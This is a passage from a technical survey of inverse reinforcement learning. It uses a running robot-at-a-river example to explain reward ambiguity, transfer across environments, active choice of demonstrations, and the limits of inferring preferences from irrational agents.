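For the river, L is the suboptimality of a route in the rain. The noisy robot's dry-weather behaviour narrows the possible rewards to the line w = 30 − 4g. Suppose the observer also knows that no reward exceeds 30 in size, so g is between 0 and 15. The wet bridge is better than the road by 9 if g = 0 and worse by 12 if g = 15, so always taking the road could lose 9 and always crossing could lose 12. The cautious policy crosses on 3/7 of wet days and can lose at most 5.1 on average. Under the true reward, it loses about 2.1.

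This guarantee depends on the limit of 30. If the limit is 50, the cautious robot crosses on 46% of wet days, and its worst-case loss rises to 8.7. With no limit, the worst-case loss is infinite for every policy. Restricting the rewards to a bounded set is therefore an assumption that needs evidence from outside the demonstrations.

Lazzati and Metelli contrast their method with that of Skalse and colleagues, in which data are adequate only if every reward that fits them leads to the same decision. Suppose one feasible reward gives two actions 1 and 0, and another gives them 0.9 and 1. The best action differs, but always choosing the first loses at most 0.1. The cautious policy takes the second action one time in eleven, which lowers the worst-case loss to about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that choosing each action half the time is better than always choosing the first, but that would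 lose 0.5 under the first reward.

Their experiment concerns a simpler decision than planning. An agent drives along a three-lane road that contains balls, squares and triangles, which a person called Alice values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm must estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. It receives one piece of feedback from demonstrations, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories.

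Across the rewards that fit this feedback, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback does not determine which policy Alice prefers. To minimise the worst-case error, the algorithm picks the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. An estimate based on an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by up to 1.64.

This illustrates the guarantee but does not test transfer to new dynamics. Lazzati and Metelli name planning under new dynamics as an application of their framework, but their algorithm handles only estimates of how much one policy is preferred to another. For planning, the worst case is generally hard to compute.

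### Averaging over the feasible set

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study a less pessimistic rule. It weights each feasible reward and chooses the policy with the lowest average suboptimality. The new environment may have different dynamics, a different discount factor or a constraint, such as a limit on fuel use.

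Applying this rule only requires planning with the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, its average suboptimality is the average of the best achievable values minus its value under the average reward. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so minimizing the average suboptimality means maximizing the policy's value under the average reward.

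In the river example, if every point on the line from g = 0 to g = 15 has equal weight, the centroid is g = 7.5 and w = 0. In the rain, the bridge is worth 5.25 and the road 6.75, so the robot takes the road, which is also the right choice under the true reward. Raising the limit from 30 to 50 doesn't move the centroid. But if the true reward had been g = 0 and w = 30, the same choice would have lost 9. The rule minimises only the average loss under the chosen weights, and doesn't guarantee a small loss under any particular reward.

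Weights that seem neutral can favour some policies over others. Suppose a robot at a junction can stop or go on to a second junction, where it chooses between two exits. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the reward for each of the four actions drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, going on is the better choice in about 62% of draws, because the robot can then pick the better of two exits. An observer with these weights would therefore expect the robot to go on before seeing any of its behaviour.

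Lazzati and Metelli show that this kind of bias affects the most popular choice of weights, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. They design weights that do not favour any policy the expert might demonstrate, though such weights are still not evidence about what the expert wants. They derive formulas for the resulting centroids for optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts, and give an efficient algorithm that estimates the centroid from recorded demonstrations alone. They also use simulations to illustrate how the resulting behaviour relates to the expert's.

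## Recovering one reward from several environments

An observer who can also watch the robot in the rain can rule out many of the misleading rewards. When the bridge succeeds only 70% of the time, a perfect robot with the true reward takes the road. That choice is optimal only if

0.9g ≥ 0.7g + 0.3w, that is, w ≤ 2g/3.

The dry-weather choice required w ≥ −4g. Both conditions can hold only if g ≥ 0, so the reward for reaching the goal cannot be negative. They also rule out a reward of 10 for both the goal and the river, which Ng and Russell's program returned for small λ, because a robot with that reward would cross the wet bridge.

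The remaining rewards still imply different best routes for weather between the two observed cases. At p = 0.9, the bridge is worth 0.9g + 0.1w and the road 0.9g, so the robot should take the bridge only if w, the reward for falling in the river, is positive. Rewards of g = 10 and w = 5 fit both observations and make the bridge the better choice, but under the true reward the bridge is worth 1 less than the road.

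Each additional kind of weather narrows the range. If the observer finds that the robot switches routes at exactly p = 0.95, the two routes must be equally good there, so w = −g. The scale of the rewards is still unknown, but a perfect robot chooses the same routes whether it gets 10 and −10 or 1 and −1. The observer can now choose the right route in any weather, as long as it excludes the useless solution in which both rewards are zero.

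A soft-optimal robot gives away even more, in only two kinds of weather, because its log odds reveal the size of the bridge's advantage. With a temperature of 1, it takes the bridge on 65% of dry trips and on about one wet trip in 150, which gives

0.08g + 0.02w = 0.6

−0.2g + 0.3w = −5.

The first equation is again w = 30 − 4g. Substituting it into the second gives 9 − 1.4g = −5, so g = 10 and w = −10. The reward with g = 0 and w = 30, which fitted the dry-weather behaviour, no longer fits, because a robot with that reward would cross the wet bridge on almost every trip.

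### What two environments leave undetermined

This solution assumes that the robot earns nothing for setting off down the road. If it instead earns an unknown amount h, the two equations have three unknowns. Watching the robot in a third kind of weather doesn't help, because the bridge's advantage is linear in p and two points already determine a line. For any number c, rewards of g = 10 + c, w = −10 + c and h = 0.1c produce the same behaviour as the true ones.

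This is the harmless kind of constant, an extra 0.1c at every step that continues after the episode ends.

The general case works in the same way. When rewards depend on states and actions, a soft-optimal expert's behaviour in one environment determines its reward up to averaged shaping. The changes to the reward that the observer can't detect are those of the form

(E − γP)v,

where v is any list of one number per state. The matrix E repeats each state's number once for every action, so (Ev)(s,a) = v(s). The matrix P averages over next states, so (Pv)(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'). The undetectable changes form a subspace with |S| dimensions, where |S| is the number of states.

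Now suppose the observer watches two experts with the same reward, one under dynamics P0 and the other under P1. A change stays undetected only if it has this form for both P0 and P1, so only the intersection of the two subspaces remains. A constant reward always lies in it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the condition for nothing else to lie in it, which they credit to Cao and colleagues and to a 2022 paper by Paul Rolland and colleagues:

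rank [E − γP0, E − γP1] = 2|S| − 1.

The brackets mean that the two matrices are placed side by side. Each has |S| independent columns, so the rank would be 2|S| if the two subspaces shared only the zero vector. Because they always share the constants, the highest possible rank is 2|S| − 1, and any other shared direction lowers it further. With 20 states and three actions, the combined matrix has 60 rows and 40 columns, and its rank must be 39.

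If the condition holds and the observer knows both experts' policies exactly, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant. This is enough for the reward to transfer to any dynamics, including ones unlike either P0 or P1.

### Environments that are too much alike

In practice, an observer has a limited number of demonstrations, so it knows each policy only approximately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank condition is not enough in this case by adding a second expert to their example with two states and two actions. The first expert moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does, so its behaviour fits the true reward and its negative equally well. The second expert moves to state 0 with probability 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises this to 0.25 + β.

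If β = 0, the second environment looks very different from the first but adds no information, because the expert there can't influence where it goes either. For any β above 0, the rank is 3, which equals the 2|S| − 1 required by the condition.

With β = 0.01, the second expert has as little control as the one whose actions led to state 0 with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.74, so the observer would again need nearly 200,000 choices to tell the true reward from its negative. With less data, the observer could easily infer the negative instead. With β = 0.75, the expert in state 0 takes action 0 29% of the time under the true reward and 77% under its negative, so about 20 choices are enough. Both versions pass the rank test because it depends only on whether the two subspaces share a direction, not on how close they come to sharing one.

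The same problem arises at the river. If the observer sees 1,000 trips in dry weather and 1,000 in the rain, the typical error in the estimate of w is about 1.2. If the second 1,000 trips are at p = 0.97 instead of in the rain, the typical error is about 7, and at p = 0.979 it is more than 70. Exact frequencies would give w = −10 in each case.

On a plane with axes g and w, exact frequencies in one kind of weather restrict the rewards to a line, and estimated frequencies restrict them to a band around it. The dry and wet lines cross at about 70°, so their bands overlap in a compact area. The lines for p = 0.98 and p = 0.97 cross at about 9°, so their bands overlap in a long sliver.

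#### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest such angle using only directions perpendicular to those already picked.

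The undetectable changes in each environment form a subspace. For two environments, the first principal angle between these subspaces is always 0 because both contain the constants. The second angle, θ2, measures how far apart they are otherwise, and it is above 0 exactly when the rank condition holds. In the two-state example, θ2 shrinks in proportion to β.

Their first transfer theorem uses this angle. Suppose that each of two experts is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, in its own environment. Then the recovered reward is ε-transferable to every possible dynamics, with

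ε = ε̂ / [η σ sin²(θ2/2)].

The number σ measures how clearly an error in the reward shows up in the experts' behaviour, and η limits how much worse an agent can do by planning with the erroneous reward. In the proof, if both experts are nearly optimal under the recovered reward, that reward lies in a narrow band around the true one in each environment, and trigonometry limits how long the overlap of the two bands can be. Dividing by sin²(θ2/2) multiplies the bound by 2 when the angle θ2 is 90°, by about 130 at 10°, and by about 13,000 at 1°.

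The second theorem puts a number on their result that a reward recovered from one expert transfers to small enough changes in the dynamics. If the expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, the loss under new dynamics is at most

(2/η) × max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θmax) },

where D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the observer considers possible and θmax is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics. More demonstrations can reduce the first term but not the second. So an observer with two experts should look for environments with a large θ2 between them, whereas an observer with only one expert can rely on the reward only where θmax is small.

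If two dynamics assign similar probabilities to the next states, all their principal angles are small. The angles can also be small when the probabilities differ, as with the powerless experts, whose probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

#### How much data the guarantee needs

The constants in the first theorem can be very large. For a soft-optimal expert, the bound grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) and with the size of the rewards relative to the temperature. In the two-state example, with γ = 0.9, a temperature of 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the guaranteed ε is more than 10^18 times ε̂, even at an angle of 90°. Replacing the usual entropy bonus with Tsallis entropy, another measure of randomness, removes the exponential growth, but the factor is still more than 10^12.

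Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm to find a suitable reward. It repeatedly computes the best policy for the current reward in each environment, then lowers the reward for whatever these policies do more often than the experts and raises it for whatever they do less often. The number of demonstrations that guarantees a given ε̂ grows with 1/ε̂², so halving ε̂ takes four times as many. Combined with a factor of 10^18, this growth makes the guarantee useless for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. But it is a worst-case bound, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether better constants are possible.

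Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also ran an experiment in which two experts moved around a 6-by-6 grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind. The wind sometimes pushed the experts a step further, and the probability of a push (the wind's strength) ranged from 0.01 to 1. The algorithm received between 1,000 and a million 100-step trajectories from each expert. The researchers then planned with the recovered reward in two new environments. One had a south wind, and the other had no wind but changed the direction in which each movement command sent the agent.

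Stronger winds made the two training environments more different and increased θ2. As the theorem predicts, the recovered reward was then closer to the true one and transferred better to both new environments, especially the one with the changed commands. The algorithm still needed a great many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain that with too few, the recovered reward fits chance features of the sample, and they suggest using a reward with fewer parameters.

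### Choosing where to watch the expert

If demonstrations are hard to obtain, an observer who can choose the environment should choose one whose outcome is hard to predict from what the observer already knows. At the river, the perfect robot took the bridge at p = 0.98 and the road at p = 0.7, so it must switch somewhere in between. Watching it at the midpoint, 0.84, halves the interval, and repeating this three more times narrows it to between 0.945 and 0.9625. The penalty for a fall is then between 0.82 and 1.67 times the reward for the goal.

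In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) use the same kind of search to recover a whole reward function. They consider a person whose unknown reward for each state stays the same across many tasks. In their example, this reward represents the principles of good driving, such as courtesy towards pedestrians. Each task adds its own known reward, such as one for parking in a particular space.

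In their construction, each state has one action that keeps the person there forever and another that leads to a reference state with zero reward and no exit. The person stays only if the state's unknown reward plus its known task reward is at least zero. By adjusting the task rewards, the observer can search every state at once for the task reward at which the person switches from leaving to staying. If all the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine each of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

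This proof changes the task reward and keeps the dynamics fixed, but Amin and colleagues note that a slightly more complicated proof works when the observer can change only the environment. In that case, the observer can learn the rewards from a perfect expert only up to scale. The environment also has to give the person some control, because if it is fixed and every policy leads to the same states, the observer learns nothing from any choice of task rewards.

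#### When the observer cannot choose

Amin and colleagues also study an agent that must handle whatever tasks come up. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal is more than ε worse than the best policy. The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every reward still possible, and it plans with the reward at the centre. Each correction rules out the rewards on one side of a cut through the centre, and the agent then fits a smaller ellipsoid around those that remain.

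If the reward has d unknown numbers, the agent needs at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) corrections, even if an adversary chooses the tasks. For 20 states and ε = 0.1, that is about 3,900. The bound is loose, but any algorithm must make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

The agent may never learn the reward. If every task is the same, for example, it can copy the first demonstration and never need another. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice could also perform well without knowing the expert's reward, but only in the expert's environment. Here, the limit on mistakes covers any sequence of tasks with different dynamics, although the agent needs a person to notice its mistakes.

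#### Regret and information

In practice, observers have a limited set of environments and cannot isolate one state at a time. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign a probability to each candidate reward. For each environment, they find the policy with the lowest expected suboptimality over these candidates. They then observe the expert in the environment where this minimum is largest, because uncertainty about the reward reduces performance most there.

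In the river example, suppose the observer thinks (g, w) is equally likely to be (10, −10) or (0, 30). In the rain, the best policy under this belief is to cross, which loses 2.5 on average. If the bridge has collapsed and p = 0, the road is better by 19 under the first reward and the bridge is better by 30 under the second, so even the best policy loses 9.5 on average. The observer should therefore watch the robot at the collapsed bridge, where a single choice is almost certain to show which reward is right.

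Kleine Buening and colleagues combined this method with AIRL on four simulated control tasks. In new test environments, rewards learned in chosen environments scored higher on every task than rewards learned in one fixed environment, such as 71 against 52 in a maze. But rewards learned in randomly picked environments did about as well as those from chosen environments on two tasks. On a swimming task, a policy learned by behavioural cloning scored 130, while the best AIRL reward scored 69.

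Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure instead how precisely an environment would pin down the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ, and that the expert is soft-optimal. The information that dynamics P provide is

H_P(θ) = the matrix of second derivatives of the best achievable value under P, with respect to θ.

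This matrix measures how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in each direction of θ. It is zero in directions we can't infer from the behaviour, such as shaping or a reward for a state the expert can never reach.

For a single choice between two routes, the formula is simple. If the expert takes the bridge with probability π, the information about a change v in the rewards is

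π(1 − π) × (change that v causes in the bridge's advantage)².

The first factor is largest when the expert is equally likely to make either choice, and close to zero when it almost always makes the same one. Trips in dry weather give no information about changes along the line w = 30 − 4g. Trips in heavy rain with p = 0.7 give only a little, because the robot takes the road more than 99% of the time. In light rain with p = 0.85, the robot takes the bridge on 12% of trips, and each trip gives about 3.4 times as much information as one in heavy rain.

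By this measure, observing the robot at the collapsed bridge is almost useless. A robot whose penalty for a fall is 9 and one whose penalty is 11 would both take the road practically every time. Observations there can distinguish between two very different rewards, but they can't refine an estimate that is already close.

#### Two phases and a guarantee

The difficulty with this measure is that it depends on the expert's true weights, which the observer is trying to find. Villin and colleagues therefore propose two phases:

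1. In the warm-up, the observer watches the expert in each available environment in turn, until the estimate of θ is reliable enough to calculate the information.
2. In the active phase, the observer compares the information each environment offers with the information collected so far, direction by direction. The next demonstration comes from the environment where this ratio is highest in some direction, and the observer then updates the estimate.

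The same ratio limits the suboptimality of the recovered reward in each environment, so the rule always picks the environment with the weakest guarantee. If the warm-up takes no more than half the demonstrations, the largest loss in any available environment shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, in proportion to

d* d_U / (number of demonstrations).

Here d_U is the number of directions of θ that at least one environment can reveal, and d* is a related measure of how noisy the demonstrations are. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations reduces this bound to about a quarter, but would only halve Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's earlier bound.

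The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. If the observer kept cycling through the environments, their number would replace d_U in the guarantee. If only one of 100 environments were informative, cycling would use 99% of the demonstrations on uninformative ones.

For an environment outside the available set, the bound has a second term, a bias that measures how much the new environment depends on directions that none of the available ones reveal. For example, training only on perfectly safe bridges would leave the penalty for a fall unknown. Only a better set of training environments can reduce this bias, however many demonstrations are collected.

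### Rewards against copied policies on unseen dynamics

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each training set contained 10 dynamics, and the observer received 100 demonstrations. The reward had separate weights for states and actions. In "uniform" sets, a reward learned under one of the dynamics transferred poorly to all the others, while in "arbitrary" sets it transferred well to some and poorly to others.

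The table shows worst-case suboptimality (lower is better) over 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100. It includes RIME, an imitation method that learns a single policy meant to work under varied dynamics, and GAIL's internal reward, which was not designed for reuse.

| What the observer learned | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
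| Reward, warm-up then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, Kleine Buening and colleagues' choice | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL's internal reward, one fixed environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Policy, copied in one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Policy, RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than a policy copied in one environment on both kinds of training set, the opposite of what the transfer argument implies. Replanning helps only if the reward is right in the ways that matter under the new dynamics, and the observer could not check that.

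The river example suggests how replanning can do harm. Rewards of g = −5 and w = 50 lie on the line w = 30 − 4g, so they fit the soft-optimal robot's dry-weather behaviour perfectly. If engineers make the bridge completely safe, a robot that replans with this reward switches to the road, because the bridge no longer gives it a chance of falling into the river, which this reward favours. A robot that copies the more frequent dry-weather choice correctly stays on the bridge.

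The result doesn't show that copying is generally better. The reward had a separate weight for every state and action, so it was much less constrained than a state-only reward or one built from a few well-chosen features. The table also reports the worst case rather than the average. When all the training dynamics provided the same information about the reward, copying and reward learning performed about equally well within the training set.

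In the uniform sets, cycling through the 10 environments for demonstrations improved the reward's score from 18.18 to 3.15. In the arbitrary sets, cycling gave 19.59, barely better than the copied policy's 20.01. Active choice lowered this to 12.63. The dynamics chosen most were those whose rewards transferred well to the others, and the one that differed most from the rest.

The version without a warm-up did best, although it has no theoretical guarantee. Villin and colleagues can't calculate the warm-up their theorem requires, so they used a third of the demonstrations for it, which they think was too cautious.

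They also generated sets of 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals. The mazes in a set had the same rewards but different walls. Without a warm-up, active choice reached the same suboptimality with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares have the same reward. An expert that reaches a goal and waits there reveals much less about the other squares.

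All these environments were small enough to solve exactly, and the expert's behavior matched the method's assumptions. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to later work.

### Estimating the reward and planning together

A second environment can help even when the observer never sees the expert there. The joint method of Hao and colleagues combines demonstrations from a source environment with ordinary recordings without rewards from the target environment, where the agent will act. The method still needs a normalisation but is less sensitive to some errors in estimating the normalised reward.

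Hao and colleagues represent the source reward by a function q that should satisfy

q = u + γP̄q,

where u comes from the expert's choice probabilities and P̄ gives the average effect of one step under the anchor policy used for the normalisation. The reward for an action is its value of q, minus the anchor policy's average in that state, plus a fixed amount.

If one solves this equation first and then plans with the resulting reward, three kinds of error can affect the plan:

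- the estimate of the source dynamics may be wrong;
- the fitted q may not solve the source equation exactly;
- the estimate of the target dynamics may be wrong.

Solving the source and target equations together removes the first-order effect of the second error. If the fitted q is slightly off, the two sides of the source equation differ by a residual

b = u + γP̄q − q,

and the distance from q to the exact solution is (I − γP̄)^(-1) b. For example, if u = 1, γ = 0.9 and the state never changes, the exact solution is q = 10. A fitted value of 9.8 leaves a residual of 1 + 8.82 − 9.8 = 0.02, and 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 is exactly the amount missing. The two-step procedure passes such errors on to the target reward wherever they differ between actions. Near the solution, the joint method in effect adds the missing amount back, so only smaller, second-order effects remain.

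The correction relies on the estimated source dynamics, so it can't remove errors in that estimate. Hao and colleagues also caution that the joint method won't perform best in every finite sample, because it must solve a larger problem with the same data.

The comparison used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations. The target environment differed from the source in its dynamics, discount factor and temperature. The observer had 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. The table shows the results for three target temperatures. Regret is the loss from following the learned policy.

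| Target temperature | Error in state values, two-step | Error in state values, joint | Regret, two-step | Regret, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The joint method reduced the mean squared error in the state values by 87–92%, but regret by only about 1–4%. An agent can misjudge how well a patient will do and still choose the right treatment, so more accurate value estimates need not lead to much better decisions. The joint method helped most when source demonstrations were scarce.

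A variant started from the two-step solution and then learned a correction jointly. At the lowest temperature, its squared error in the reward was 18.62, compared with 5.63 for the two-step method, and its regret was 0.168, the same as the full joint method's. In this test, the variant learned a less accurate reward than the two-step method but a slightly better policy.

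## When the observed agent is not optimal

Suppose the robot at the river crosses the wet bridge on every trip. If it plans perfectly, its reward for falling in must be at least two-thirds of its reward for reaching the goal. But it may not have noticed the rain, or it may plan badly. The methods described so far assume that the observer knows how an agent's reward produces its actions. No standard behaviour model describes people accurately, so someone observing people knows neither what they want nor how well they pursue it.

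### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate these two unknowns. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows π perfectly.

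Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy π. This pair fits the person's behaviour, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. An assistant who wants to help the person can't avoid the problem by choosing a cautious policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

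Nobody would believe in a planner that ignores the reward, so the natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations. One can measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. But three absurd pairs turn out to have very short programs:

- a reward of zero everywhere, and a planner that always returns π;
- a reward of 1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward;
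- the negative of that reward, and a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Adding a few lines to a program for the policy π gives a program for any of these planner-reward pairs. No pair that produces π can have a much shorter program, because applying its planner to its reward is already a way to compute π.

Reversing the reward leaves the policy unchanged if the planner is reversed too. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats R as p would treat −R. Then −p with −R gives the same policy as p with R, and the reversed pair takes barely longer to describe. If p always finds the best policy for a reward, −p always finds the worst one. At the river, a robot that maximises rewards of 10 for the goal and −10 for the river makes the same choices as one that minimises rewards of −10 for the goal and 10 for the river.

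These two robots also act the same way in every kind of weather, so a second environment can't remove this ambiguity. It did remove most of the ambiguity that remains when the behaviour model is correct.

The last step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable for a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how biased the person is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and one person may change their mind about them. A reasonable pair has to include all this information, which the policy doesn't contain.

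The conjecture is less convincing for agents that plan well. The shortest description of a perfect robot's policy may be "the best policy for this reward", in which case the true pair is about as short as the absurd ones. Even then, simplicity doesn't distinguish the true pair from the absurd ones, which include its exact opposite.

### Assumptions, other evidence and learned biases

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People regularly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The paper calls these normative assumptions and suggests looking for a minimal set that a machine could use. One such assumption is that the expert is nearly optimal, though this is often wrong.

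Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works through the nights and still finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work. A model that instead assumes a strong preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and a machine trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

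Evidence from inside the agent can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand, and she calls when Bob bets confidently. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are opposites. If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see which calculation she performed, provided that the variables meant what their names suggest. With a human brain, most of the problem is working out what the parts mean.

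An observer can also learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, predicting the demonstrator's policy from a map and a reward function. They then held the network fixed and searched for the reward that best explained new behaviour. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the observer knew the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In the other, it knew none, but the network started as a near-optimal planner and then adjusted to the behaviour.

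The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids. Some were short-sighted or tempted by nearby rewards. Overconfident agents overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result, and underconfident agents underestimated it. Each type also had a noisy version. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward.

| Demonstrator | Exact planner, assumes optimal | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes noisily optimal | Network, learned from known rewards | Network, started near optimal |
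|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Noisy | 8.7% | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 8.7% | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Average of all 12 types | 71.9% | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming a fixed one. Without known rewards or a near-optimal starting point, the network's score fell to about zero, as one would expect from the impossibility result.

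Shah and colleagues nevertheless consider the benefit small compared with the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planner. This is true for the demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did better on all six types, but with some of the noisy ones the exact planner failed almost completely. An exact planner that allowed for noise would have been a fairer comparison. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method would work on people.

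Treating an overconfident demonstrator as optimal did almost no harm. Shah and colleagues suspect that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows the observer where that square is, however badly the demonstrator judged the risks along the way. Bias can even reveal more than rational behaviour would. *Human irrationality (2021)* gives an example in which a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever its reward is. An optimistic human risks falling in to get the larger of two prizes, and so shows which one is larger.

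Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the planner in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They trained a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples labelled with the true rewards. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task; it can be a gesture, for example. They proved that with enough data, and under some technical conditions, the prediction approaches the best one possible from the observed behaviour. They tested the method on simulated robot arms.

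The labels in this method supply exactly the information missing from behaviour, so the method does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann. Labels are readily available in simulations, but with real people, someone has to say what the person in each example wanted. The guarantee covers only new behaviour of the same kind as the examples.

### How much error a behaviour model can tolerate

If no model of people is exactly right, it matters how wrong a model can be before the reward inferred with it becomes useless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data. They judge the inferred reward by two criteria. The weaker criterion requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward in the expert's environment, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies there in the same order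 as the true reward does.

A model that assumes a perfect expert tolerates no errors, even by the weaker standard. By that standard, the Boltzmann-rational model yields the right optimal policies for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact frequencies. By the stronger standard, both the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models tolerate only a wrong temperature.

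Random mistakes do little harm when an observer uses the Boltzmann model. At the river, the observer will correctly conclude that the dry bridge is the better route whether the robot takes it on 55% of trips or on 99%. But if an irrational fear of bridges makes the robot take the road on 60% of trips, the observer will wrongly conclude that the road is better, because a consistent mistake produces the same behavior as a preference.

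#### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models can guarantee either standard if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or the dynamics in the expert's environment. The one exception is that an error in the discount factor doesn't matter if actions have no effect on the next state. Here the observer has described the expert's situation incorrectly, whereas the earlier theorem about transfer involved a change of environment.

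The soft-optimal robot that takes the dry bridge on 65% of trips shows how sensitive the inferred reward can be to the assumed discount factor. An observer who knows that the robot's discount factor is 0.9 and that the goal is worth 10 correctly infers a reward of −10 for the river. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.92 infers 0, and one who thinks it is 0.95 infers 15. The last observer overestimates how good the bridge route looks to the robot, and so concludes that the robot must like the river, since it doesn't take the bridge more often.

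A small mistake about the bridge has a similar effect. An observer who believes the probability of a safe crossing is 0.99 instead of 0.98 infers a reward of −30 for falling in, and one who believes it is 0.96 infers a reward of 0.

With g = 10, all these rewards still make the bridge the better route in dry weather. If the observer doesn't know g, rewards that fit the behaviour may not do even that. For example, g = −20 and w = 20 fit the behaviour perfectly if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99. With the true factor of 0.9, they make the road the better route, because the robot would want to delay reaching the goal.

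The theorems require exactly the same optimal policies or rankings, so they leave open whether small mistakes in the model usually cause small errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate presumed that they would, then measured the error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using their distance between rewards. They call a model ε-robust to a type of behaviour if every reward the model could infer from that behaviour is within ε of the true one. They conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

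This result shows only what can happen. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate discuss, wrong behaviour models caused large errors, but improving the models reduced them. So it seems worth making a model of human behaviour more accurate, even though there is no general guarantee that a fairly accurate one is good enough.

### Experts with mistaken beliefs

The expert can be the one who is wrong about the dynamics. Suppose the robot never notices the rain and takes the wet bridge on 65% of trips, just as it does in dry weather. An observer who assumes that it knows the true probabilities has two equations:

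0.08g + 0.02w = 0.6

−0.2g + 0.3w = 0.6.

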